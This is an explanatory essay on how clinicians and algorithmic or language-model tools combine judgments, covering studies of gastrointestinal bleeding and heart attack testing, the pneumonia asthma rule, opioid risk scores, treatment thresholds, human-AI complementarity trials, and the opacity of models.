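Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of patients, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor should overrule it only if some extra fact makes it more likely to be wrong than right for this patient. Because the odds start at nine to one in the formula's favor, that fact must be more than nine times as common among patients the formula gets wrong as among those it gets right. Being unable to swallow meets that threshold, but a vague sense that the patient looks well may not.

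A systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most people who quote these figures take them as proof that the alerts are bad, but *Learning from Disagreement*, whose corresponding author works for a company, argues that each override records an expert's preference about a real patient and that developers should treat it as valuable data. This is half right. A doctor may dismiss an alert because they know something important about the patient that the system doesn't, because they wrongly think they do, or because they have already seen too many alerts that morning. The click is the same in each case, so someone has to find out what happened to the patient to tell them apart.

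### Do clinicians' extra facts help?

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. They compared emergency doctors' admission decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. Guidelines allow patients with a score of 0 or 1 to go home. They counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

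The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Who or what decides | Needed admission, sent home | Did not need admission, admitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | 4 | 440 | 55% |
| Admit if the score is above 0 | 4 | 470 | 53% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 8 | 390 | 60% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 110 | 90 | 79% |

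The score is more accurate than the doctors at any cut-off above 0 in the table, but the doctors were also using information beyond the nine facts. To test for this, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used only those facts, the swaps would have helped about as often as they hurt. Across 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2, a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. In the other pairs it changed nothing, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. No formula built only on the nine facts could have replaced the doctors' additional information.

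The doctors did have extra knowledge, but it improved predictions little on average. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees using the nine facts and the score could not tell patients apart. Within those groups, the doctors' decisions still correlated with which patients did badly. But adding the decisions to the prediction reduced its average squared error on 724 new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, in experiments reported in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), people did no better than algorithms on average but were more accurate on particular cases that researchers could identify in advance.

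A model given only nine facts is also a weak comparison for clinicians. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the language model o1 worked from the full text of emergency notes, which contain much of what the doctors and nurses had noticed. Once a nurse types "looks grey, on blood thinners", the model has that information too. The swapping test cannot easily measure what clinicians know beyond the notes, because it needs patients whose data match, and no two patients have matching notes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend naturally to such rich data.

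*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they received clinical information about the patient that the AI did not have. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave those predictions too little weight.

Doctors do less well with heart attacks. Obermeyer writes in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* that up to 90% of the tests emergency departments run for blocked heart arteries are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. He and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients had a blockage, and compared its predictions with doctors' testing decisions.

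When a doctor does not test a patient whom a model rates as high-risk for a heart attack, the doctor may know something the model does not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this by following the untested patients. Those with high predicted risk went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, including deaths, often enough to show that many should have been tested. The doctors had also tested many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it. Doctors on some hospital shifts test more readily than those on others, and patients do not choose their shift, so the researchers could treat this variation as a natural experiment. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better. The doctors seemed to have too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to vivid signs such as chest pain.

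These results do not contradict the ones on bleeding. A doctor can have useful facts that the model lacks and still combine the information badly, like the doctor in the invented example who was always off by two points. The heart attack model also used much richer records than nine numbers, so there were fewer useful facts that only the doctors knew.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested machine learning on the decision whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or treat them at home. The models predicted which patients would die. The most accurate were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted risk factors. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen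 patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) Another, less accurate program produced an easily read list of rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. Hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, people with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

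The model had learned how likely patients were to die given the care they had received, but an admitting doctor needs to know how likely a patient is to die if sent home. The two risks are close enough for most patients, but for people with asthma the model predicted a low risk when the risk at home was high. A hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would have withheld the treatment that made them look safe. The reverse happens when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients, which makes the drug look deadly in the records.

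The project's researchers chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate than the neural network, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural network too, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive unusually intensive care, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective.

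Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea had not been measured, presumably because doctors skip that test when a patient looks healthy. The model was therefore using some of the doctors' private information indirectly, through their decisions not to order the test. It would lose that information if a hospital started testing everyone.

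An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or change it so that asthma raises the risk. The size of the increase is a matter of clinical judgement, because too few people with asthma went without intensive treatment for the data to show it. The expert will also correct only the patterns that look odd. Whether a pattern needs correcting depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the original model is right for a health insurer, which needs to forecast what will happen under ordinary care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

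### Labels that are opinions

A model also inherits any mistakes in its labels, and many medical labels are expert opinions. An image classifier trained on specialists' verdicts learns to predict what specialists would write. Suppose they overlook one early cancer in ten and mark those images healthy. A model that copied them perfectly would score 100% against their labels and still miss one early cancer in ten. A model that caught those cancers would score lower, because each one would count as a false alarm.

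Obermeyer raises this difficulty for heart attacks. A heart attack is a blockage that starves part of the heart muscle, but no column in a hospital database records this. A developer has to use a recorded sign instead, such as a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, or a certain change on the heart trace. Each choice produces a somewhat different model, and doctors who see only the model's output may not know which sign the developer chose.

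If a doctor sends a patient home without a test, nobody finds out whether the test would have been positive, so the patient has no label. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it means that a model may learn mostly from patients whom doctors thought worth testing. Alur and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting the patients who went home and came back within 30 days. Checking untested patients for later heart attacks serves the same purpose.

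Testing a judgement fairly requires a label that does not depend on it, though such a label is not always available. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) examined what radiologists' written reports could add to a computer's reading of a chest X-ray. It used blood tests, including troponin, to identify patients with heart trouble. Labels taken from the reports themselves would have made the reports look far more informative than they are.

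### A patient's word against a number

Clinicians gather evidence in person from what patients tell them, but it counts only if they believe it. American states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, of who receives opioid painkillers and other controlled drugs. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) examines NarxCare, the dominant software for turning such data into a score for a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker, Bamboo Health, has not disclosed how the score works. Drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, Pozzi lists some of the factors used: how far the patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many doctors write the prescriptions, how the patient pays, any criminal record and any history of sexual abuse.

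Many of the factors that raise a patient's risk score have innocent explanations. People in the countryside travel a long way to a pharmacy, and people with complicated illnesses see many specialists. Women are more likely than men to report sexual abuse, so a score that counts such reports will tend to rate them as riskier.

Pozzi retells a case first reported by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. A young woman called Kathryn had severe abdominal pain from endometriosis, which opioids mostly controlled. She went to the hospital in great pain, and a couple of days later the staff sent her home, still unwell, without an explanation. Her gynecologist then stopped treating her. She eventually worked out that her opioid risk score was very high because her sick pets had needed strong drugs. She could not find a way to clear her record, and other doctors continued to refuse her opioids.

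Bamboo Health states that the score should aid medical decisions and should never be the sole reason for refusing a drug. But doctors have reasons to give it more weight. Those who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk becoming known for overprescribing and, in the worst case, losing their license. In interviews that Pozzi quotes, one doctor tries to keep the database secret from patients. Another pulls up the report, tells the patient that they don't seem to have been honest, and refuses the prescription.

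Pozzi calls this hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong people suffer when society's shared concepts do not let them make sense of their own experience. Pozzi argues that the score replaces the medical meaning of addiction with its own, which neither doctor nor patient can contest. That may describe Kathryn on the day she left the hospital, but she later understood her situation well, and nobody acted on her explanation. Fricker's other category, testimonial injustice, in which people give a speaker less credit than she deserves, seems to fit better.

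One reported case cannot show how often the score is wrong, and outsiders cannot work that out while the method remains secret. The software's supporters also measure its success by the fall in opioid prescriptions, as Pozzi notes, again following Oliva, so refusing Kathryn her painkillers counts as a success.

### When to treat

Suppose that a clinician and a model agree about the evidence and that the probability is accurate. They still need a rule for acting on it, and the usual one, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975, weighs two quantities. B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when the gain is larger, which works out as

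p > H / (B + H).

Suppose a man has had one unexplained blackout, and a model gives a 25% chance that it was an epileptic seizure. A drug would prevent further seizures but can make the hands tremble. If the benefit counts as 4 and the harm as 1, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1+4), or 20%, and he should take the drug. If he repairs watches for a living and counts the harm double, the threshold rises to 2/(2+4), or 33%, and he should not. A better model would not help, because the 25% is correct in both cases. The doctor cannot learn from the records how he weighs the tremor either, and may not know what he does for a living.

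The value of private information also depends on the threshold. Guo and colleagues define the value of an extra finding as how much the best available decision improves when the finding is added to the model's prediction. Suppose the model puts a group of patients at 25%, and half of them have a sign that only an examination reveals. If the sign raises the probability to 40% and its absence lowers it to 10%, the examination is useful to both kinds of patient, because their thresholds of 20% and 33% lie between those two probabilities. If the probability moves only to 28% or 22%, the examination changes neither decision, and the first man should still take the drug and the watch repairer should still refuse it.

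Judging a rule by its accuracy counts every mistake equally, which means setting B equal to H and puts the threshold at 50%. In the table of bleeding patients, the most accurate rule admits only those with a score above 7. For every 1,000 patients, it sends home about 110 who needed to stay. Moving the cut-off from 7 to 1 reduces that to about 8 but adds some 300 needless admissions, nearly three for each patient no longer sent home by mistake. Anyone who thinks a missed bleed is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary hospital stay should prefer the less accurate rule. Alur and colleagues report that American and international guidelines go further and expect a rule to catch at least 99% of the patients who need care. The guideline writers reached that figure by deciding how many needless admissions are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed, and a patient who dreads hospitals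 might decide differently.

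## Complementarity: when a clinician and a model together beat the better of the two

Clinicians and models have different information and make different mistakes, so combining the strengths of both could produce better decisions than the clinician alone or the model alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or sometimes synergy.

Many studies report only that a model improved its users' performance, which does not establish complementarity. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly alone and 85% with a model's help, while the model alone gets 90% right. The model improves the doctor's accuracy by ten points, but the pair still does five points worse than the model alone. A hospital that would never let the model act alone cares mostly about the gain, but one deciding whether a doctor needs to see every case also has to know about the loss.

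### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinician and a model answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. The numbers are invented.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The clinician answers first, then sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. When the two agree, the clinician has no reason to change anything, so the pair gets 69 cases right and 4 wrong. The result depends on the other 27. Let *a* be the share of the model's 21 correct corrections that the clinician accepts, and *s* the share of the clinician's own 6 correct answers that survive when the model contradicts them. Then

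team accuracy = 69 + 21*a* + 6*s*.

A clinician who ignored the model would score 75, one who always followed it would score 90, and one who somehow always picked the right side would score 96. The pair beats the model only if 69 + 21*a* + 6*s* is more than 90, which simplifies to

6*s* > 21(1 − *a*).

The left side counts the cases that the clinician saves by keeping a correct answer when the model is wrong, and the right side counts the valid corrections that the clinician rejects. Suppose the clinician never gives up a correct answer but rejects one valid correction in three. That saves six cases and loses seven, so the pair scores 89. This is 14 points better than the clinician alone but one point worse than the model alone. No pair can beat the model here if the clinician rejects that many valid corrections, because there are only six cases to save.

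Written as a ratio, the inequality requires the clinician to be more than 3.5 times (21/6) as likely to stand firm when right as when wrong. This is easier to meet than the last section's nine-to-one test for overruling a 90% accurate formula, because the clinician's disagreement is itself evidence that the model is wrong. The model is wrong in 10 of the 100 cases but in 6 of the 27 where the two disagree, so disagreement raises the chance of a model error from 10% to 22%.

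As the model improves, it becomes harder for a clinician working with it to beat the model alone. Suppose the model improves to 95 right out of 100, so that the clinician alone is right in only 3 cases and the model alone in 23. When the two disagree, the clinician must now be almost eight times as likely to stand firm when right as when wrong. Even judging every disagreement perfectly would add only three percentage points.

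### The same rule in seven clinical datasets

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this kind of inequality holds generally. They assume nothing about how a clinician or a model reaches an answer, and look only at who was right before and after the clinician saw the model's answer. If the clinician never abandons an answer that the model shares, the pair beats both members exactly when the clinician's refusals to follow the model and switches to its answer are each right more often than wrong. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, only the refusals need checking, because if they pass, the switches do too. Likewise, if the clinician is more accurate, only the switches need checking.

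Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved that, in general, nobody can beat both the clinician and the model by using only their overall accuracy. Someone who knows only that the model is 90% accurate and the clinician 75% can do no better than follow the model every time. To do better, they need to know something about the case at hand.

Campagner and colleagues then applied the theory to seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns below are *a* and *s*, worked out from the published counts.

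| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct corrections accepted (*a*) | Own correct answers kept (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
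| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

In the last three rows, the pair did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and the clinicians alone had done better than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone had done better than the clinicians, and the pair's performance fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less willing to correct it.

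Their own counts point to a different explanation. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, but accepted only 16% to 41% of its correct corrections. The pairs fell short because the clinicians relied on the AI too little, a mistake that lowers accuracy most when the AI is the better of the two.

The successes also need careful interpretation. A few clinicians changed their answer even though the AI agreed with it, and in a yes-or-no task the AI is unlikely to have prompted such a change. In the ulcerative colitis data, these changes were for the better 52 times and for the worse 15 times. They account for more than half of the pair's gain over the clinicians alone, and a second look at the video without AI might have produced the same gain. The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain but used only seven orthopedists and 12 images.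 The bowel lesion study is the most convincing, with 21 endoscopists, 504 video clips and a real AI tool. Only these last two studies used real AI, while the other five simulated it. Both showed complementarity, but in both the AI was also less accurate than the clinicians, so the data cannot show whether the use of real AI or its lower accuracy explains the result.

### Counting the same evidence twice

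A clinician can also go wrong when the model agrees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A single flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient, and they worked from separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%, which might justify a risky treatment that a single flag would not.

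Now suppose the clinician and the model looked at the same X-ray and always flag the same patients. The model's flag adds no information, so the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A clinician who took the agreement as confirmation would be about 83% sure of a disease that roughly 14 in 15 of these patients do not have. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence, and so counting that evidence twice.

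Amin and colleagues treat everything knowable about a patient as many small, equally useful clues. The clinician has some and the model has some, and the overlap is the share of the model's clues that the clinician already had. Suppose the clinician has ten clues and general medical knowledge is worth another ten. The clinician's average squared error is then 0.50, on a scale where someone with only the general knowledge has an error of 1. A model then reports an estimate based on five clues, and the clinician combines it with their own as if all five were new.

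- If the clinician already had one of the five, the error falls from 0.50 to 0.43, which is almost as good as a perfect reasoner could manage.
- If the clinician already had four of the five, the error rises to 0.53. A perfect reasoner would have got it down slightly, to 0.49.

The model alone would have an error of 0.67 in both cases, so whether it helps or harms the clinician depends entirely on the overlap.

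In general, when less than half of a model's information is familiar to the clinician, even a weak model helps a clinician who double-counts. When more than half is familiar, a weak model does harm and must become much stronger before it helps. Above a higher level of overlap, three quarters for the clinician in this example, assistance is never the best arrangement, because the clinician does better alone until the model overtakes them and the model does better alone after that. Amin and colleagues find that as models improve, automation eventually becomes the best arrangement at every level of overlap unless clinicians get better at using the model. This would never happen with a clinician who combined the evidence perfectly, because any new information would help.

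They argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of medicine and stays fairly stable from one generation of models to the next, since a better model extracts more from the same information. It changes when the available information changes, for example when a hospital installs new sensors. This is a problem for language models that read hospital notes. Because clinicians write the notes, fuller notes make the model better but also make its output repeat more of what the clinician already thought. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what clinicians miss, which might lower the models' scores when tested alone but still make them more useful.

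Their theory includes only one bias, which makes people give too much weight to a familiar opinion. But the clinicians in the seven datasets mostly gave the AI too little weight when it contradicted them. A radiologist may do both, taking the AI's agreement as strong confirmation and dismissing its disagreement. In a yes-or-no task, overweighting agreement leaves the radiologist's answer unchanged but makes them too confident in it. Accuracy tables would miss this overconfidence, which might harm a patient if it leads the doctor to skip a confirming test.

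Overlapping errors make a gain from the model harder to guarantee, even for a person who reasons well, when that person does not know how good the model is. Doctors are usually in this position just after their hospital updates its software. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that such a person is guaranteed to gain from the model if its errors tend to run in the opposite direction from their own. If the errors tend to coincide, a guaranteed gain requires a better model and a less reliable person, which is closer to replacing the person than to complementing them. In the invented table above, the clinician and the model are both wrong in 4 cases, compared with an expected 2.5 if their errors were unrelated.

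Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting questions and predictions in social science, and found that the errors tended to coincide. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed weakened the pattern but did not reliably remove it. None of their data is medical, and a doctor who can examine the patient probably has more information of their own than a forecaster who reads the same news as the model.

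### What the pooled experiments found

The best-known summary of the evidence, published by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did clearly worse on average than the better of the two at tasks that involve choosing or predicting an answer, as diagnosis does, but better on average at creative tasks such as writing or making images.

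Results also depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. Combining them helped when the people were more accurate and made results worse when the AI was. The seven clinical datasets show the same pattern, and the arithmetic of the hundred cases explains much of it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, uses the finding to question whether doctors should double-check AI at all, which bears on who should have the final say.

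These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most involved simple classifiers and hardly any involved a capable language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and add that the results varied greatly. I², the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain, was 97.7%, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic.

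Although the systems studied were older, the finding is not obviously too pessimistic for newer ones. Stronger models leave fewer errors for a clinician to correct, so the same human habits would do more harm. But doctors may work better with a language model than with a classifier that only returns a label, because they can ask it why it favors a diagnosis and what would change its answer. Only trials can show which effect is larger.

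*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of all 74 studies behind the Vaccaro summary, argues that the poor average result comes from experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. The criticism is fair, because a clinician who never finds out when they were right to reject the model's advice cannot get better at deciding when to reject it. Most hospitals give poor feedback too, so the experiments may be realistic in this respect, but a hospital could improve its feedback.

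The evidence from medicine alone is slightly more encouraging. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that pairs rarely achieve full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than one after the other. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a doctor's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, gives figures apparently from the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, fewer than half of the pairs beat both members, and some did worse.

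### Trials with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work on written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources and GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients but had never been publicly released, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing which group they came from.

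The physicians' typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

Part of that gap probably comes from the set-up. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT once or never. The score also rewards complete lists of findings, which a program can produce more easily than a doctor with ten minutes per case. Even so, physicians with access to a model that scored 92% scored only 76% themselves, and the scoring method is unlikely to explain all of that difference. The trial cannot show how correct answers were lost, because nobody recorded what the physicians in the GPT-4 group thought before they consulted it.

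*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two later trials, both from 2025, that compared the same three arrangements. Goh's group tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions, using five cases presented gradually. McDuff and colleagues gave 20 internists 302 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a version of Google's PaLM 2 model with extra medical training.

Prof. Valmed is a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that Kremer and colleagues tested it on difficult rheumatology cases with 82 physicians from seven hospitals. All the physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then one group consulted Prof. Valmed and the other used its ordinary search tools. The system's solo score comes from ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than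 humans when diagnosing rheum disease*.

The newest system, *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), puts each case to several language models and uses another program, trained on past cases, to reconcile their answers. The test involved 23 physicians from 10 hospitals and 1,287 cases, 371 of them rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if every step was right, from first suspicion through diagnosis and treatment to prognosis.

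| Trial | What the score measures | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, diagnosis, 2024 | Quality of reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4, treatment, 2025 | Quality of reasoning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| PaLM 2, puzzling cases, 2025 | Right diagnosis in a list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Prof. Valmed, rheumatology, 2026 | Right first diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
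| RareLens, rare diseases, 2026 | Every step right | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

Physicians with a model did not beat the model alone in any of the five, though they came close on treatment decisions and matched it in rheumatology. In the rheumatology trial, physicians rose from 22.2% unaided to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, but those given ordinary search tools rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. Without that comparison group, the gain would have appeared to come from the model, although a second look with a search engine produced a similar one.

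The RareLens trial recorded physicians' opinions before and after they saw the system's answer, so it shows how they used the advice. At the screening step, which asked whether the patient might have a rare disease, the advice led them to correct about half of their mistakes and abandon only 7% of their correct answers. Assisted physicians caught 57% of the rare cases, up from 37% unaided but still below RareLens's 78%. Such losses compound when a case has to be right at every step, which partly explains why the final gap is so wide.

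Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians had anchored on their own first diagnosis, but did not measure this. They also note that other studies found larger benefits when the model gathered the information first and the doctor reviewed it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and likewise found that the pair did not always beat the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

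All of these trials used written cases, so they provide limited evidence about care on a ward. The physician and the model read the same text, which meant the physician had no information that the model lacked. The trials therefore tested only one of the two sources of complementarity, which is whether doctors and models make different mistakes and the doctors can tell which of them is wrong. A doctor working with a model at the bedside might do better than in these trials, but might also do worse, because a busy doctor has less time to think about a disagreement than a volunteer in a study.

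### When a formula does the combining

Doctors and models make different mistakes, even on written cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues showed this in 2025 with more than 2,000 cases and 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online project, as UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes. They added five language models' answers and combined all the answers by a fixed method, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. Groups of models outperformed 85% of the individual physicians, and groups that mixed physicians and models did best. Adding a single model to a group of physicians, or a single physician to a group of models, improved the result. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, physicians often knew the answer when the models failed.

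When a clinician and a model together beat the better of the two at open-ended diagnosis, a probable reason is that an open question has thousands of possible answers. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree, but two people who misdiagnose a strange rash will usually name different diseases. If a clinician and a model give the same unusual diagnosis, they are therefore likely to be right, unless both took the mistake from the same source.

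This result helps explain the failures in the trials. The pairs could have done better, but the physicians missed the potential gain when choosing between their own answer and the model's. The result does not show that a hospital could easily achieve this gain, because the method works best with several physicians per case, and most patients see one.

### After the fact, and at what cost

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think that researchers expect too much of complementarity. Nobody can know that a clinician and a model together have outperformed each alone until the true diagnoses are known. A clinician who disagrees with the model about a patient therefore cannot check whether this is a case in which the pair does well, and if the true diagnosis were available, nobody would need the model. Even afterwards,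 measuring complementarity requires records that hospitals rarely keep: the clinician's answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer and the final decision. An update to the model can then make the measurement obsolete.

Complementarity is also relative, so a pair can achieve it and still perform poorly. For example, a clinician and a model that are each right 50% of the time alone achieve it if they are right 55% of the time together. A pair can also do better on average but worse for one group of patients. The term covers both a gain of ten percentage points that takes a minute and a gain of half a point that takes an hour.

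They propose treating complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than as the goal. In their view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, and the clinician, the model and the fixed procedure by which they work together count as a single process. A patient has good reason to accept the pair's diagnosis if that process is reliable. Support for its reliability can come from a record of outperforming both the clinician and the model, sound validation, well-calibrated confidence, staff training, and checks after every update. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, but a clinician who simply followed it would be perfectly reliable.

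For cost they propose a sum:

net gain = gain − λ × cost.

The gain is the improvement over the better member, the cost might be hours of clinicians' time, and λ is the smallest improvement that the institution demands for each unit of cost. If, in the same hundred cases, the clinician accepts 19 of the model's 21 correct corrections and keeps 4 of their own 6 correct answers, the pair scores 92 and makes two fewer errors than the model alone. If each case takes six minutes of the clinician's time, the improvement takes ten hours. A hospital that demands one avoided error for every four hours would use the clinician's time elsewhere (2 − 10/4 = −0.5), while one that accepts an avoided error for every eight hours would keep the arrangement (2 − 10/8 = 0.75). Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report the chosen λ, since whether a pair is worth its cost depends on it.

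The remedy helps the patient, the manager and the regulator more than it helps the clinician. A good record gives a patient reason to trust the clinic's way of working, but it does not help clinicians decide whether to trust the model or their own judgment in a particular case. The net gain calculation also applies only when the pair outperforms both of its members, which leaves out a result that many hospitals would welcome. In the rheumatology trial, physicians using Prof. Valmed were no more accurate than physicians using ordinary search tools, but they took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. By the strict definition there was no complementarity, so there was no net gain to calculate.

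## Opacity: what justifies acting on an output nobody can trace

A doctor can have good evidence that a model is usually right without knowing how it produced a given output. People disagree about whether the doctor may act on such an output, partly because they use "opacity" for three kinds of ignorance.

### What users may not know

Users may not know which variables a model takes or how it combines them. Outsiders don't know this about NarxCare, the opioid risk score, because its maker keeps the method secret. Publishing everything about a deep neural network would hardly help, since nobody can follow millions of multiplications. Durán and Jongsma (2021) write in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that if someone stopped such a program halfway, no person could account for its state at that moment or predict what it would do next.

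Users may also not know why the model produced a particular output for a patient. An eye doctor may understand how developers train image classifiers and still not know whether this one flagged a retina because of a small bleed or a smudge on the camera lens. By contrast, a doctor using the pneumonia score CURB-65 can trace the result by counting the points.

They may also not know whether the model is reliable in this clinic and for this kind of patient. Someone can have the other kinds of knowledge and still lack this one. Anyone can read CURB-65's five items, but reading them does not show how well the score predicts death in a hospital where many patients have HIV. Conversely, a clinic that has checked a classifier against specialists' examinations of its own patients knows how often the classifier is right there, but may know nothing else about it.

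### An account the patient can discuss

In 2021 people came to be vaccinated against Covid-19 having heard that some vaccines could, very rarely, cause fatal blood clots. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, uses the case to describe what patients want from a doctor. The doctor could give them the probabilities, which satisfied some. Others would want to know where the figures came from, what they meant for someone with their own history, and why the doctor recommended the vaccine anyway. Funer builds an argument on this kind of conversation:

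1. Expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but the doctor is entitled to give it only if the patient can, at least in principle, ask for the reasons and weigh them.
2. Most clinical decisions depend on what the patient values as well as on medical facts, so the reasons have to cover both.
3. An opaque output comes with neither kind of reason.
4. A doctor who adopts the output cannot supply the missing reasons, because nothing connects it to the rest of what the doctor knows.
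5. So the further a decision reaches into a patient's life, the more traceable the process behind a recommendation has to be.

Funer accepts that many patients never question their doctor, but thinks it matters that the doctor could answer if they did. Funer makes the same point in reply to London, who compared opaque models with lithium and with the hidden workings of a doctor's own mind. A patient can question a doctor and judge whether the answers are coherent.

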